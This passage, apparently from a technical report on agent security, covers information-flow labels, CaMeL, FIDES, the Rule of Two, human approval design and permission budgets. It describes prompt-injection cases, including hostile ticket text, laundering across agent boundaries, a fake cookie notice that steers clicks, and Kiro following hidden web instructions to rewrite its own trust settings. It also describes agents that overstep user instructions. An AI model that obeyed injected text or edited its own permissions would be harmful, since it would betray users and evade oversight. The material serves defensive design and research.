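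Zhou and Zhang also propose effect contracts, which describe the records a tool may read, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. A monitor could compare a contract with the approved policy before each call. If the contract omits an effect, the monitor will miss it. For example, a mail tool might start sending a copy of every message to an outside translation service while its name and arguments stay the same. The company would then have to update the contract and decide whether the user's approval still covers what the tool does.

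## Can restrictions stay attached to data after an agent has read it?

A monitor can check that a message goes to the right customer, but it can't detect from the call whether a sentence in the message came from a personnel record. The scheduling agent that explained Tom's absence in the ticket notes passed every check because the platform kept no link between the note and the record it came from. Christodorescu and colleagues classify at least nine of 11 real attacks on agents as breaches of secure information flow, and fewer than half as breaches of least privilege.

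Information-flow control keeps restrictions attached to data by giving the data a label. Software copies the label to anything the agent derives from the data and checks the label before the result goes anywhere else.

### How labels combine

The method goes back to computer security models from the 1970s, which *SPA* (2026) summarises. Bell and LaPadula's model protects confidentiality by preventing sensitive data from flowing to anyone not authorized to receive it. Denning's model gives every value a security class, orders the classes, and lets data flow only where that order permits. Biba's model protects integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data, by preventing less trusted data from influencing an action that requires more trusted input.

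Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both kinds of label to agents. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a value, and an integrity label can mark the value as trusted or untrusted. When an agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B

the result is trusted only if A and B are both trusted

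Suppose a customer complains in a ticket that Tom never called back. The HR manager asks the support agent to compare the complaint with Tom's personnel record, and the company lets the agent read both for this task. The agent concludes that Tom didn't call back because he was recovering from surgery.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Customer, Tom, other clerks, HR manager | No, because the customer wrote it |
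| Personnel record | Tom, HR manager | Yes |
| The agent's conclusion | Tom, HR manager | No |

The agent may put the conclusion somewhere only if the label covers everyone who can read it there:

readers at the destination ⊆ readers on the label

| Proposed use | Readers at the destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email it to the customer | Customer | Refuse |
| Save it to the ticket | Customer, Tom, other clerks, HR manager | Refuse |
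| Show it to the HR manager | HR manager | Allow |

An internal note on the ticket would hide the conclusion from the customer but not from the other clerks, so the check would block the note too.

The integrity label matters if the HR manager then asks the agent to enter a warning in Tom's file. She is allowed to read everything involved, but the customer's text has influenced the conclusion and could contain a hostile instruction. Costa and colleagues propose that an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to act and all its inputs are trusted. Under that rule, the agent couldn't enter the warning, though the HR manager could still do it herself.

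The readers check limits where a misled agent can send data, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. If a company used only the integrity check, an agent following a trusted instruction could still send data to the wrong people, on the assumption that the user intended it.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Labels are hard to carry through a language model because it mixes everything in its input, and software can't determine which record influenced which word. The cautious solution is to give the output the strictest label of anything the model received. But then, once the agent read a single customer's ticket, everything it did afterwards would be labeled untrusted.

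Google DeepMind's CaMeL avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the procedure with an assistant that looks up an address in an email. For the support agent, suppose the clerk asks it to email the courier named in ticket 4127 and find out where the parcel is:

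1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: read the ticket, find the courier's address in it, and send a question to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It reads the ticket, stores the text in a variable, and records where the text came from and who may read it.
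3. The program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address. The interpreter records that the answer depends on the customer's text.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the company's policy. Because the address came from an untrusted source, it asks the clerk to approve the message unless the address is on a list of trusted ones.

A hidden instruction to forward every open ticket can't add a step, because the planner finished its program before the interpreter opened the ticket. But the instruction might make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the courier's. In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models, but according to the CaMeL paper, his design couldn't detect this substitution. CaMeL can detect it because its interpreter tracks where the address came from.

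The arrangement also improves privacy. The company that hosts the planning model never receives the ticket, and the second model's task is easier, so a customer might run a smaller model for it on its own machines.

The main drawback is that the planner can't react to what the agent finds. If a manager asks the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, the planner can't determine which tools those tasks need. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the program must handle results that the planner never receives.

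### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. After each tool call, software compares the labels on the result with the label on the planner's input. It shows the planner any part that wouldn't make the planner's label stricter, stores the rest in variables, and shows the planner only the variables' names. For an email, the planner might see the date but only a variable name in place of the body.

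The planner can pass a variable to another tool without opening it. If the planner opens the variable, its own input takes on the stricter label, and the policy may block later actions.

FIDES can sometimes get around this by asking a narrow question. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. A separate model without tools reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. The planner sees the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the separate model extract the details into another variable, which the calendar tool then uses. A yes or no carries at most one bit, too little for a new instruction, so a company's policy might accept it even from an untrusted email.

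Zhou and Zhang rightly object that one bit can still decide something important. If the question is whether anyone has approved a confidential draft for release, an attacker only needs a hostile document that produces a yes. The short answer keeps the attacker from choosing a new action, but the company still has to decide which sources may be used to answer which questions. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests, so their results don't show how safe it is.

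### Fewer attacks, and fewer finished tasks

Without policy checks, 152 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

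The checks also stopped agents from finishing legitimate tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Share of tasks completed with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. The policy allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted data, so an ordinary agent lost nothing there. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Better models can't remove all of the loss, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

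Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a similar drop in completed runs when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. In the runs that finished, one attack succeeded with the checks off and none with them on.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. This suggests that a company could get much of CaMeL's protection without labelling any data. The exception was a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that let whoever wrote the file choose which tool to call.

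### Instructions that cross from one agent to another

CaMeL protects each agent separately, but a group of agents that all run it can still be vulnerable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, then told a notification agent to send Julie the summary. The database contained a hostile instruction, which ended up in the summary.

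Neither of the first two planners saw the hostile text. But the notification agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a request from its user, so its planner read the summary too. That planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. For example, the coordinator might tell the next agent to "send the attached text to the attached recipient", with the text and recipient stored in variables that the agent's planner can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent.

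Across five models, attacks on a version of AgentDojo with several agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit this weakness, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without protection, so they are probably too weak to test the newest models well.

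On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on data, so the figures reflect only the effect of planning in advance.

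### Agents that work through a screen

Planning in advance is much harder for agents that click through websites, because the plan has to cover screens the planner hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it could predict. As the program runs, one model describes the screen, another checks a prediction such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. At best, the agents kept 57% of the performance of leading models that could view the screen as they worked.

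An attacker can't add a branch to an agent's plan but may be able to choose which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that an agent trying to dismiss the notice would click through to the attacker's site. A policy on data is little help, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

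Two other designs let software check what a click means. Zhou and Zhang describe SPIDES, which labels the elements of a web page and applies the labels when the agent types or clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which uses approved maps of a website's operations, so it can allow one operation on a site and block another. A list of permitted sites would allow both. COBRA can't yet judge the meaning of free text or detect an effect hidden behind a valid request.

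### Leaks through a line that never runs

Tracking where data goes is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable to "well paid", then changes it to "not well paid" if Tom's salary is below a limit. It then emails an outsider only if the variable is still "well paid".

If Tom's salary is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as dependent on the salary. The email passes the check, and the outsider who receives it can infer that Tom is well paid. CaMeL also retries failed programs, which creates a second leak. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so enough retries could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

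Costa and colleagues deliberately left a related gap in FIDES. The system tracks the data in each action but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of action. They argue that closing the gap would mean forbidding almost every outward action once the agent had read anything secret.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out accidental leaks, and proved its security in the proof checker Lean. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while it works. It shows that secret or untrusted data can't change what a protected observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through exceptions to this rule that the program declares.

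With GPT-5.2, an agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. The comparison somewhat favors the LLMbda agent, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can make exceptions to its own. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's text with a different payment request. Labels can't prevent this, because the user told the agent to act on the file.

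### A simpler rule: no more than two of three

Most companies don't have software that tracks labels through an agent's work. They can more easily check which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. A new session starts with nothing in the model's input. For the support agent, the rule leaves these choices:

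| Properties kept | What the agent can do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Read tickets and accounts, and draft replies | Sending replies without a clerk |
| Untrusted input and outward action | Answer tickets from published help articles | Looking up the customer's account |
| Private data and outward action | Update accounts from verified internal sources | Reading what customers write |

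The trifecta covers only data theft. In one of AppOmni's ServiceNow tests, a hostile instruction led an agent to give the attacker the administrator role, which does harm even if no data leaves the platform. Meta's rule covers this case because it also applies to actions that change something, such as granting a role. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*. Later, posting as simonw in a discussion thread of the same name, he objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful even without private data. For instance, the agent in the table's second row could send customers false promises about refunds.

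The rule forbids the kind of agent many companies want most, one that reads a ticket at night, looks up the account and sends the answer without supervision. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or another reliable check supervises it, but acknowledges that this suits background work poorly. An agent can also switch properties partway through a task. It might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, so that any hostile text it had picked up couldn't make it send data out.

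A system that uses labels could allow the night-time reply if everything in it came from data the customer may read. The Rule of Two doesn't allow this exception because it depends only on what the agent is able to do, not on which data ends up in the message. But the rule doesn't require anyone to label records.

Willison supports the rule with a study of 12 published defences against hostile prompts. Attackers who could adapt their methods beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The study is strong evidence against relying on filters, but it doesn't measure how well the rule works. Meta illustrates the rule only with hypothetical agents, and warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

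### Who labels the records?

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a store in which each sensitive record is labeled with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The owner can enter these details, but a company with millions of existing records can't label each one by hand, so software can also infer them from the platform's access control lists.

Inferring labels from permission lists takes little effort, but every mistake in the lists carries over to the labels. A company therefore has to correct its permissions first, as it would for the rule on shared channels.

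Integrity labels depend on who can write to a field, so fields in the same record often need different labels. For example, the platform generates a ticket's number and opening time, while the customer writes its description. Costa and colleagues suggest that an email's sender address could count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, even though the email's body can't.

Labels can also disappear when data leaves the software that tracks them. Suppose the agent copies a sentence from a customer's complaint into an internal note. The copy passes the readers check, because everyone who can open the note may also read the complaint. But if the ticket module stores only the text, the "untrusted" label is lost, and an agent that later reads the note may trust it because it appears under a clerk's name. The company could store the label with the note, or treat every field that agents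 can write to as untrusted.

### Who may lift a label?

Labels only get stricter as an agent combines more data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where eventually every value carries every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. It suggests graded labels that estimate how much of the source's information a result contains. These would be less restrictive, but somebody would have to decide how much information should trigger a restriction, and even a single word can be sensitive.

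Costa and colleagues mention another approach, in which software identifies the messages that influenced an answer. It then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a third approach, in which a subagent that has read untrusted data can keep using tools, but labels determine which calls it may still make. For example, it could search the help articles after reading a ticket, but not change an account.

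Some tasks require someone to lift a label. Declassification allows the release of specified sensitive data, and endorsement lets an agent treat specified untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. In the missed-call example, the HR manager might let the agent tell the customer that Tom was away that day but keep the surgery confidential. The agent shouldn't make that decision after reading the ticket, because the ticket could contain an instruction to release everything.

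The agent written in LLMbda makes its endorsements earlier. Its planner writes them into the program before the agent reads any outside data, and an auditor can find each one in the code. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to make endorsements, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. But the two successful attacks depended on an endorsement, and the agent blocked the same attack without the endorsement. An endorsement affects only integrity, so a program that trusts a customer's text still can't disclose a salary to that customer.

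The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything. A company can avoid some of those requests by building the exception into a tool, such as the one that returns only the dates of an absence. Whoever approves that tool decides once what may leave the HR module.

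## When should an agent get more authority, and who should approve it?

A company can build exceptions into a tool for the needs it can predict. Other needs come up during a job, for example when the support agent finds that a customer has a special contract that the agent can't open. Someone then has to decide whether to give the agent more access, and for how long.

### One action or a wider grant

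Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a person's explicit confirmation, which either permits one sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do from then on. The two choices can appear as adjacent buttons on a screen. Suppose the agent has drafted a reply to ticket 4127 and asks the clerk whether to send it. If she clicks "send", the agent sends that one message and its permissions don't change. If she clicks "always allow", the agent may send any reply to any customer.

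Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in a company's cloud systems, has separate controls for access and approval. According to Microsoft, the agent's permissions determine what it can reach, its run mode determines whether it asks before acting, and it needs both to act. If it lacks a permission, it has to request temporary access, even when it otherwise works without supervision.

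Users often turn single approvals into standing ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the agent's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on the machine, so they permitted far more than the command whose prompts had annoyed the user.

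### Supervised and autonomous execution

Under supervised execution, an agent waits for a person's consent before it acts, whereas under autonomous execution it acts and reports afterwards. Atlassian offers both modes in Request Resolver, an agent for its support platform. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* explains that the supervised agent proposes a plan and waits for a team member to start it, while the autonomous agent assigns itself the request and begins. Approving a whole plan is less work than approving every step, but the person approves it before the agent has read the information it will find while carrying out the plan.

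Other platforms offer finer control over supervision. According to *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, ServiceNow lets customers set supervision for each tool, so the support agent could read tickets freely but wait for approval before sending a reply. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes rules that allow a tool call, deny it or ask for approval, depending on the user's role and whether the tool reads, writes or deletes. The read, write and delete categories are coarse, since correcting a typo and creating a project that strangers can see would both count as writing.

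A supervised mode may also leave some actions unsupervised. In Azure SRE Agent's review mode, a person approves changes to cloud systems, but the agent can send emails and post to Teams without approval. A company that wants to review those messages has to add a separate control.

Microsoft advises starting an agent in review mode, watching it for two to four weeks, and then letting it act alone in cases that people consistently approve. This approach is sensible if reviewers actually read what they are approving.

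### Which actions need a person

Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, that reach people outside the company, that spend money, or that change permissions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology, asks companies to require it at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the human oversight still works. For the support agent, a company might divide the decisions like this:

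| Proposed action | Reason for the rule | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | The clerk can delete it | Nobody |
| Send a reply to the customer | The company can't call it back | The clerk |
| Delete a customer's account | The data may be gone for good | A supervisor |
| Pay a refund of $500 | Money leaves the company | Someone in finance |
| Get access to the HR module | Every later action could use it | The owner of the HR module |

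An agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions need approval. The Five Eyes intelligence partners published guidance in May 2026 that leaves this decision to the system's designers, CyberScoop reported. Atlassian's agent pauses in both of its modes at steps where it has "low confidence", which can include deleting files and sending external email. An agent that is confidently wrong might not pause, so a fixed list of actions that need approval is safer.

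Changes to the agent's own permissions belong on that list even when they look minor, because the agent can use them to remove every other rule on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes them among the more than 20 kinds of action that auto mode's automatic reviewer blocks by default.

### Keeping the proposer and the approver apart

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody should be able to complete a high-stakes action alone. For example, companies have long required one employee to request a payment and another to release it. An agent can undermine this rule. If a clerk tells her agent to propose a refund and then approves it herself, the log lists two parties even though only one person made the decision.

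GitHub has a good rule for approving software changes written by its agent, Copilot. Copilot can ask the developer who assigned the work to review a change. But according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the repository requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the change too.

In September 2026 GitHub also added a setting, off by default, that makes Copilot's approval of a pull request count towards the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can limit it to certain files, such as documentation. If someone adds to the change afterwards, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does for a human reviewer. A company that switches this on should still have a person approve changes that Copilot wrote, since the model may miss the same mistake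 in review that it missed when writing the code.

An attacker might also impersonate the second approver. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the attacker posed as an administrator and confirmed the action when the agent asked. With another administrator's email address, the attacker could probably have given a second approval the same way. Approvers should therefore have to prove their identity separately for each high-stakes approval.

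For everyday replies a second person would be a waste. The clerk knows the customer, and a poor draft does limited harm.

### What the 93% figure shows

Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to an article published on 25 March 2026 by John Hughes, an engineer at Anthropic. This is the most quoted number about approval, and Parkinson and colleagues cite it to support their view that people tend to approve broad increases in authority to get on with their work.

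Users rarely refuse, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are unsafe. A perfect reviewer would approve 930 of them. A reviewer who approved 93% at random would also approve about 930, including about 65 of the unsafe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the prompts were for unsafe actions, so the approval rate isn't enough to distinguish perfect review from random approval.

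By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. For comparison, Anthropic reported that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People evidently refuse some requests, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous.

### Experiments on approval fatigue

Anthropic then measured mistakes directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

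The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with an automatic reviewer. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to look dangerous.

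In two independent experiments, people refused far more:

| Experiment | Unsafe or excessive requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 unpaid volunteers, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. The tasks differed in several ways, but one likely reason these results differ from Anthropic's is that bad requests were common in both experiments. Most requests at work are harmless, so the Anthropic result is probably closer to what a busy clerk would do.

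People don't necessarily supervise an agent more carefully when it asks for approval less often. Yan had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day in which it took 11 actions the user's tasks required and tried seven that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions. The assistant asked one group to approve or block every action. Another group first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unneeded actions that participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

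Participants usually put off the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of their 140 rules. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested offer of $12 insurance. But a company can't assume that letting employees write their own rules will keep an agent within its task. An administrator who knows that the support agent has no need for bank details should set that rule to "never".

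### Showing the effect instead of the next step

A reviewer can also fail because the approval prompt leaves out necessary information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

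The experiment compared four prompts, each with 20 reviewers:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

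The last prompt quoted the user's original limit, named the exact file and recipient, and showed that the file came from raw invoices. Reviewers could open the events that supported this claim about the file's source. The facts came from a monitor that recorded the agent's calls, because a misled agent might describe its own calls wrongly.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It was uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped further, because after adjustment the plausible range ran from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A company can use these prompts to improve a decision that a person has to make, but shouldn't rely on them as the only safeguard.

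An approval should also expire if the action changes. Hossain and colleagues tie approval to the inputs the person reviewed and check again if those inputs differ. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed operation can run after its approval is no longer valid, for example if a customer's address changes while a message is waiting to be sent.

### An approved web page and an unapproved program

Even an accurate approval prompt can lead to actions the user never agreed to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions go through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't tell users enough, often because it showed a short command that would run a whole script.

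*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), published on 20 July after joint research with Eran Segal, describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon Web Services' coding tool with a built-in agent. A developer asked Kiro to fetch a web page and gave permission when Kiro asked for it. The page contained hidden instructions, and Kiro followed them. It changed the settings that determine which outside tools it starts, and so ran an attacker's program with the developer's rights.

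The developer had approved reading a web page. Kiro then changed its settings without asking, or in some cases showed a warning but applied the change whatever the developer answered. A better description of the page wouldn't have helped, because the approval prompt was already accurate but covered only the reading step.

Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw in February 2026 and later confirmed that AWS had fixed it. AWS didn't list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) described a closely related flaw in how Kiro writes files, and AWS acknowledged working with another company, Cymulate, on that flaw.

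Fishbein concludes that the platform must protect high-risk actions even when an attacker has completely misled the model. For Kiro, that meant blocking the agent from rewriting its own limits. The support agent likewise shouldn't be able to edit its role mask or its list of approved tools, even if the clerk agrees.

### What asking costs, and what not asking leaves open

Careful approval takes time. If the support agent drafts 200 replies a day and the clerk takes 33 seconds to check each, she spends almost two hours a day on approvals. She may still save time overall, but she can't leave the agent to work overnight.

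When GitHub's Copilot changes code, automated jobs test the result, and these jobs may have access to passwords. GitHub therefore has a person approve each run by default. This slowed developers down, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to skip the approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic reviewer complete about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have adopted it first.

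That reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share to only 89.6%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version let 17% through. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes systems.

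*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research designs with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. It found that the commercial agents often made users choose between approving frequent permission prompts and relying on an automatic reviewer that they could neither inspect nor control much.

Giving the agent permanent access removes the approval prompts, but a hostile ticket or a mistake can then lead to misuse of that access at any time. If the agent needs access to contracts for one hour a month, permanent access also leaves them exposed for the other 719 hours of a 30-day month.

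### Authority that expires

Temporary elevation gives a principal extra permissions for a limited time. Companies already use it for administrators, who work with ordinary accounts and request more permissions when a job requires them. The clerk could let the support agent read one customer's contract for ten minutes, and the platform would then withdraw the permission.

A temporary permission, like a short-lived token, protects less against a misled agent than against theft, because the agent still holds the permission while it works on a ticket containing malicious instructions. The permission therefore has to be narrow in scope as well as short-lived.

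In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version, elastic least privilege, in which extra authority has a price that the agent can compare before choosing a plan. A separate component issues the permissions and enforces the limits. Their example is a coding agent on GitHub whose user works with two public repositories and 48 private ones:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
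|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds, at no cost | Reading reported issues in the public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain without a change of policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 |
| Ceiling | What no budget can buy | Deleting repositories, administering them, or combining three risky properties |
| Lease | How long an extra permission lasts | Up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
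| Budget | What it can spend on extra permissions | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

Each extra permission gets a score based on its weight (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and on how many of the Rule of Two's three risky properties the session has acquired. Those properties are exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.

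cost per minute = total weight of extra permissions × multiplier

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − number of properties ÷ 3)

One property gives a multiplier of 1.5, and two give 3. With three the formula would divide by zero, and the issuer refuses the request outright. Suppose the agent has to repair a public project:

| Request | Properties in the session | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read reported issues | Untrusted input | None, because this is in the baseline |
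| Also read the code | Untrusted input | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Also write a fix | Untrusted input, outward action | (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 |
| Also read a private repository | All three | Refused |

Adding write access also raises the rate for read access, because the new multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds. If another company's envelope allowed administration, that permission alone would use 9 × 3 = 27 units a minute in a session with two properties.

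An agent that takes these prices into account would find the fault before requesting write access. In an illustrative simulation, it spends 93 units this way and holds write access for six minutes. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would cost 20 × 12 = 240 units. Repeated requests cost slightly more, to discourage agents from making them.

The simulation also includes an attack, in which a hostile issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication because the session already has the other two properties, exposure to untrusted text and access to private code. Both still count after the agent gives up its read permission, since the code may still be in the model's input. Each additional private repository also uses more of the agent's budget than the last, so the agent can get only eight, and the owner receives one unusual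 request for 22 more instead of 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all eight permissions.

Nobody has tested the proposal on a working agent. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and they leave open whether agents would respond to prices at all. The ToolPrivBench experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because labels showing each tool's privilege cost mainly delayed one model's use of the stronger tools. However, those labels weren't tied to a budget, whereas under the proposal an agent that runs out of units has to stop or ask its owner.

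The limits would hold even if the agent ignored the prices, but only if every route to the data went through the issuer and someone had labelled the risky properties correctly. A flow with system rights, like the one that looks up contracts on ServiceNow, would bypass the budget. An attacker could also block legitimate work by using up the agent's budget.

A budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm the agent does in that time. An agent can disclose a salary file in seconds. If misuse of a permission can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues would therefore put that permission under the ceiling or have a person approve each use.

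## How can an organisation test a boundary and stop an agent that crosses it?

Suppose the company tests its support agent on 500 old tickets, and the agent never opens a personnel record. It may still have permission to open all the records. It didn't open them because of how the model behaved, which might change after an update or in response to a hostile ticket. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects its permissions would still have allowed.

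To find those effects, a tester has to remove the model from the test. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control layer for companies' agents, replaces the agent with a script that always sends the forbidden request. If the request fails, something other than the model's judgement stopped it.

Even well-known products need this kind of test. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports 13 experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The experiments covered limits whose documentation didn't show whether code enforced them or the model was only instructed to follow them. The access checks were in individual tools. A test of the file tool alone would have passed, even though the agent could use the shell, which runs typed commands, to write a file that the file tool had refused to write.

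### The worst an agent could do

OpenAI's guide defines three measures that help a company decide which agents to test first. They give different results for the support agent depending on who sends its replies:

| Measure | Meaning | If the clerk sends replies | If the agent sends replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can reach | Tickets and drafts | Tickets, drafts and customers' inboxes |
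| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible once the controls work | The clerk overlooks another customer's details in a draft | Another customer's details reach a stranger |
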